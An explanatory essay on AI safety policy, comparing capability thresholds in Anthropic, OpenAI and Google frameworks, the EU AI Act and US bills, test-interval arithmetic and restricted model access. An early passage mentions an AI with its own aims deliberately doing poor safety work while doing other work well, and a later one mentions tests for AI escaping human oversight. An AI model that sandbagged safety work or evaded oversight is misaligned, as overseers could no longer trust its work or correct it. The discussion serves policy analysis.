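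By late 2026, AI was leading a substantial share of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, and there was no good evidence that it could overpower humanity. This fits Carlsmith's view that AI can become useful before it becomes uncontrollable. It is weaker evidence that AI can greatly improve safety in time, because much of Anthropic's research and development makes AI more capable. Some dangerous abilities have arrived alongside useful ones, as hacking did in Claude Mythos Preview.

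Carlsmith identifies two ways the plan could fail even if there is a sweet spot. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, or an AI with its own aims might deliberately do poor safety work while doing other work well. AI might also learn to improve AI capabilities, and so speed up its own development, long before it can do much alignment research to make its successors safe. A commenter on Carlsmith's next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this may be unavoidable because developers can measure progress in capabilities through revenue or chip production, and can recover from a failed attempt. But they have to judge alignment partly by fallible human opinion, and may not get a second chance if they fail.

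## What should safety rules assume about the distance between capabilities?

Developers and lawmakers have to write safety rules before anyone has settled how far apart AI capabilities are. If capabilities arrive at different times, it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each danger, so that each safeguard can start when the relevant ability appears. A single trigger, such as the amount of computing used in training, suits capabilities that arrive together. Current rules and proposals use both approaches, sometimes in the same document.

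### Thresholds in company frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies on severe risks. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of a specific ability that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards.

The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and restated its Critical level for hacking in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Uplift" means help beyond what people could get without generative AI.

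| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Hacking | No threshold | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
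| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Separate thresholds have been useful at OpenAI, where different dangers became urgent at different times. In June 2025, the company was preparing for its models to reach the High level in biology. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it did not have to wait for the model to become equally dangerous in other areas.

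A list protects only against the dangers on it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, even though the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at building exploits. Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which the other two companies' lists leave out.

In these frameworks, general ability still helps determine when a company runs its tests. Google uses a model's size and general benchmark scores, among other things, to judge whether the model needs another full assessment after further training. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of rule. Scores on different tests rise together, so a jump in general ability is a good reason to test for everything. But abilities are uneven, so the company needs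 the individual results to choose its safeguards.

Both companies treat AI research as an exception. Anthropic writes that automated AI research alone could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Google recommends stronger protection against theft for a model that can fully automate AI research than for one that crosses its thresholds for weapons or hacking. Anyone with a model that can fully automate AI research and enough computing power could soon build systems far beyond the weapons and hacking thresholds.

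This threshold is hard to measure. Anthropic's version requires as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the speedup. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it by as much. A model could therefore be very good at AI research without meeting the threshold.

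### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that have "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the strictest rules to models below that threshold.

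The generality test exempts most harmless specialized models. A hurricane forecasting model would not count as general-purpose no matter how much computing power it used, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines list weather and chess models as examples that fall outside the definition.

It can also miss a dangerous specialist. Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters. Its training used roughly

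6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a quarter of the EU threshold, and a model that works only with DNA is hard to call general. Adding the missing genomes would barely change the amount of computing but might make the model much more dangerous.

The amount of computing used to train a general model also doesn't show whether it has dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without the documents related to biological threats, and each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. If a company did the same with models large enough to cross the EU threshold, the Act would presume that both had systemic risk. The company would have to persuade the Commission that the filtered model didn't.

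### Two proposals in the US Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level ability or better across a broad range of domains. This definition relies on practical distance because it covers what a system could soon become as well as what it can do now.

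"Easily" is hard to define. Fine-tuning a model into a coding agent can cost about $2,000, while training one of the strongest agents costs far more. Limiting the money, computing and time allowed for the modification would make the definition easier to test, although better training methods could later bring more systems within it.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece. One trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors' press release claimed that today's models can already do both, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw existing systems.

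A ban on any system with one such trait makes sense only if that trait is close to superintelligence. This is plausible for a general model that can do AI research by itself, but much less so for a specialised program that finds faster ways to multiply large grids of numbers, a calculation that neural networks rely on. Such a program might greatly accelerate AI research but be unable to do anything else. The bill, whose penalties include up to 20 years in prison, could therefore ban a safe specialised program along with a dangerous general model.

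Other parts of the bill suggest that dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones. Sanders and Casar want a new federal agency to supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Moonshot's results suggest that this could be difficult. The company removed security data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its gains in hacking.

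Casar has also proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The bill would focus on the ability most likely to bring other capabilities closer, but it would still need a way to measure acceleration. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a doubling would break the law.

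A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would require government testing of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the text on congress.wiki, one purpose of the tests would be to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. The government would therefore try to measure the distance to these dangers instead of assuming it. But the computing threshold, like the EU's, could require tests of a very large weather model while exempting a smaller system that was good at hacking.

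### How much warning would a test give?

Suppose capability X always appears two months before a dangerous capability Y, and a developer tests for X every six months. If X is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, the developer finds it three months late on average. In two cases out of three, X appears within four months after a test, so Y has arrived by the time of the next one.

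If L is the lag between X and Y, and T is the time between tests, then

average warning = L − T/2

chance that Y has already arrived = 1 − L/T, or 0 if L is at least as long as T

| Lag from X to Y | Time between tests | Average warning | Chance that Y has already arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | −1 month | 2 in 3 |
| 2 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 1 in 3 |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1.5 months | 0 |
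| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 0 |

If a developer tests for capability X every six months, and a capability that needs a safeguard follows X by twelve months, the developer gets at least six months' warning. If the lag is only two months, testing more often helps but can't give more than two months' warning. If the safeguard takes four months to build, the developer has to start building it before X appears or delay the model.

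Testing more often can also make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the normal interval between its assessments from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It also required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which includes better training methods as well as extra computation. A rule like this can catch a sudden improvement between scheduled assessments.

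Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones to warn it if a model could reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. This works like choosing an earlier X, though it is hard to know how much earlier it should be. Anthropic once aimed to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing, but acknowledged in 2024 that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

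The example also assumes that capabilities appear gradually. But a company may train a new model that has both X and Y when its previous model had neither, and then X would give no warning of Y. Testing every model before release would still prevent the public from getting Y without safeguards. However, employees may use a model for months before its release, so tests need to cover internal use too.

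### What does each mistake cost?

A rule that wrongly treats two capabilities as close burdens harmless systems. A rule that wrongly treats them as separate lets a dangerous system through. Let p be the probability that a useful system is also close to a dangerous capability, B the rule's cost if the system is harmless, and H the harm that the rule would prevent, minus its cost, if the system is dangerous. The rule is worthwhile on average if

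p > B / (B + H)

Suppose H is $1 billion. A rule that requires a $1 million test is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.1%, while a rule that bans a product worth $500 million to its users is worthwhile only if p is above one third. These figures are invented, and nobody can put a reliable price on a catastrophe, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact amounts. A weak suspicion that two capabilities are close can justify a cheap test, but a ban needs much stronger evidence unless the possible harm is enormous.

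Safety rules should make different assumptions about different systems. A general model trained on a large share of human writing and code may be close to many dangerous capabilities, so it makes sense to test it for all the serious ones, including those its developer did not intend to teach. A weather model doesn't need these tests, but a model trained on virus genomes should be tested for dangerous biological capabilities even if it can't hold a conversation.

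Rules that burden harmless systems also affect what developers choose to build. If a company has to meet the same requirements whether or not it filters its training data, the rules give it no reason to pay for filtering. A regulator could presume that a general model is close to a dangerous capability and relax the requirements if the developer shows otherwise. The developer would need a low test score and evidence that the missing ability was hard to restore through retraining or prompting.

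Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A government can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, although the rule may already have driven some companies out of business. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The case for assuming that capabilities are close together is therefore stronger before an open-weight release than before a small trial that the developer can stop.

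### Regulating uses instead of models

Some researchers would avoid much of this problem by regulating what people do with AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that whether a capability is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and banks' checks on payments can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

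On this view, regulators can require a hospital to show that its diagnostic system works and punish a company that uses AI to deceive customers. They can do this without knowing how close the ability to write persuasively is to the ability to commit fraud. The EU AI Act already partly takes this approach, with extra duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and education. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that keeping powerful models in a few companies' hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one company's safeguards failed. They prefer to strengthen defences throughout society.

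Their approach works well when a visible organisation uses AI for a known purpose. It is weaker against someone planning a biological attack, who won't register the use or follow the rules and could cause irreversible harm. It also helps little when the dangerous use happens inside an AI company. If automated research quickly produced a much more capable system, the important decisions would come before any customer had used it.

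Defences also take time to build. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to Carlini and colleagues. Delaying a model's release gives other people time to prepare, so rules for models and defences against misuse can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where those defences already exist and a failure would be small enough to learn from.

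### Restricted access

If defence and attack need the same skill, a developer can't release one without the other, but it can choose who gets both. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies responsible for critical software and to open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues explain that the aim was to let defenders secure important systems before similar models became widely available.

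Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier security tools did. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash, once raised fears that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard way for developers to find flaws before release. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release their models carelessly.

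Developers can use the same approach in biology. Anthropic blocks some answers that could help people make weapons, but it can exempt trusted users from the filters, so a vaccine researcher could get help that the company refuses to strangers. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Developers then have to judge people instead of working out how to separate capabilities, and they can get that wrong too. A criminal might steal an approved user's account, and a small hospital or volunteer programmer might never get access, though they need protection as much as a large company does.

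Restricted access also protects people only until somebody else releases a comparable model. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, or about four and a half months. Open-weight models lag in hacking by an estimated four to seven months, which is close enough to this that delays matter. The 135 days begin only after professional reviewers have checked a serious flaw and Anthropic has reported it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write a repair and persuade users to install it. If a similar open-weight model arrives before they finish, attackers will be able to find the same flaws while many computers are still vulnerable.
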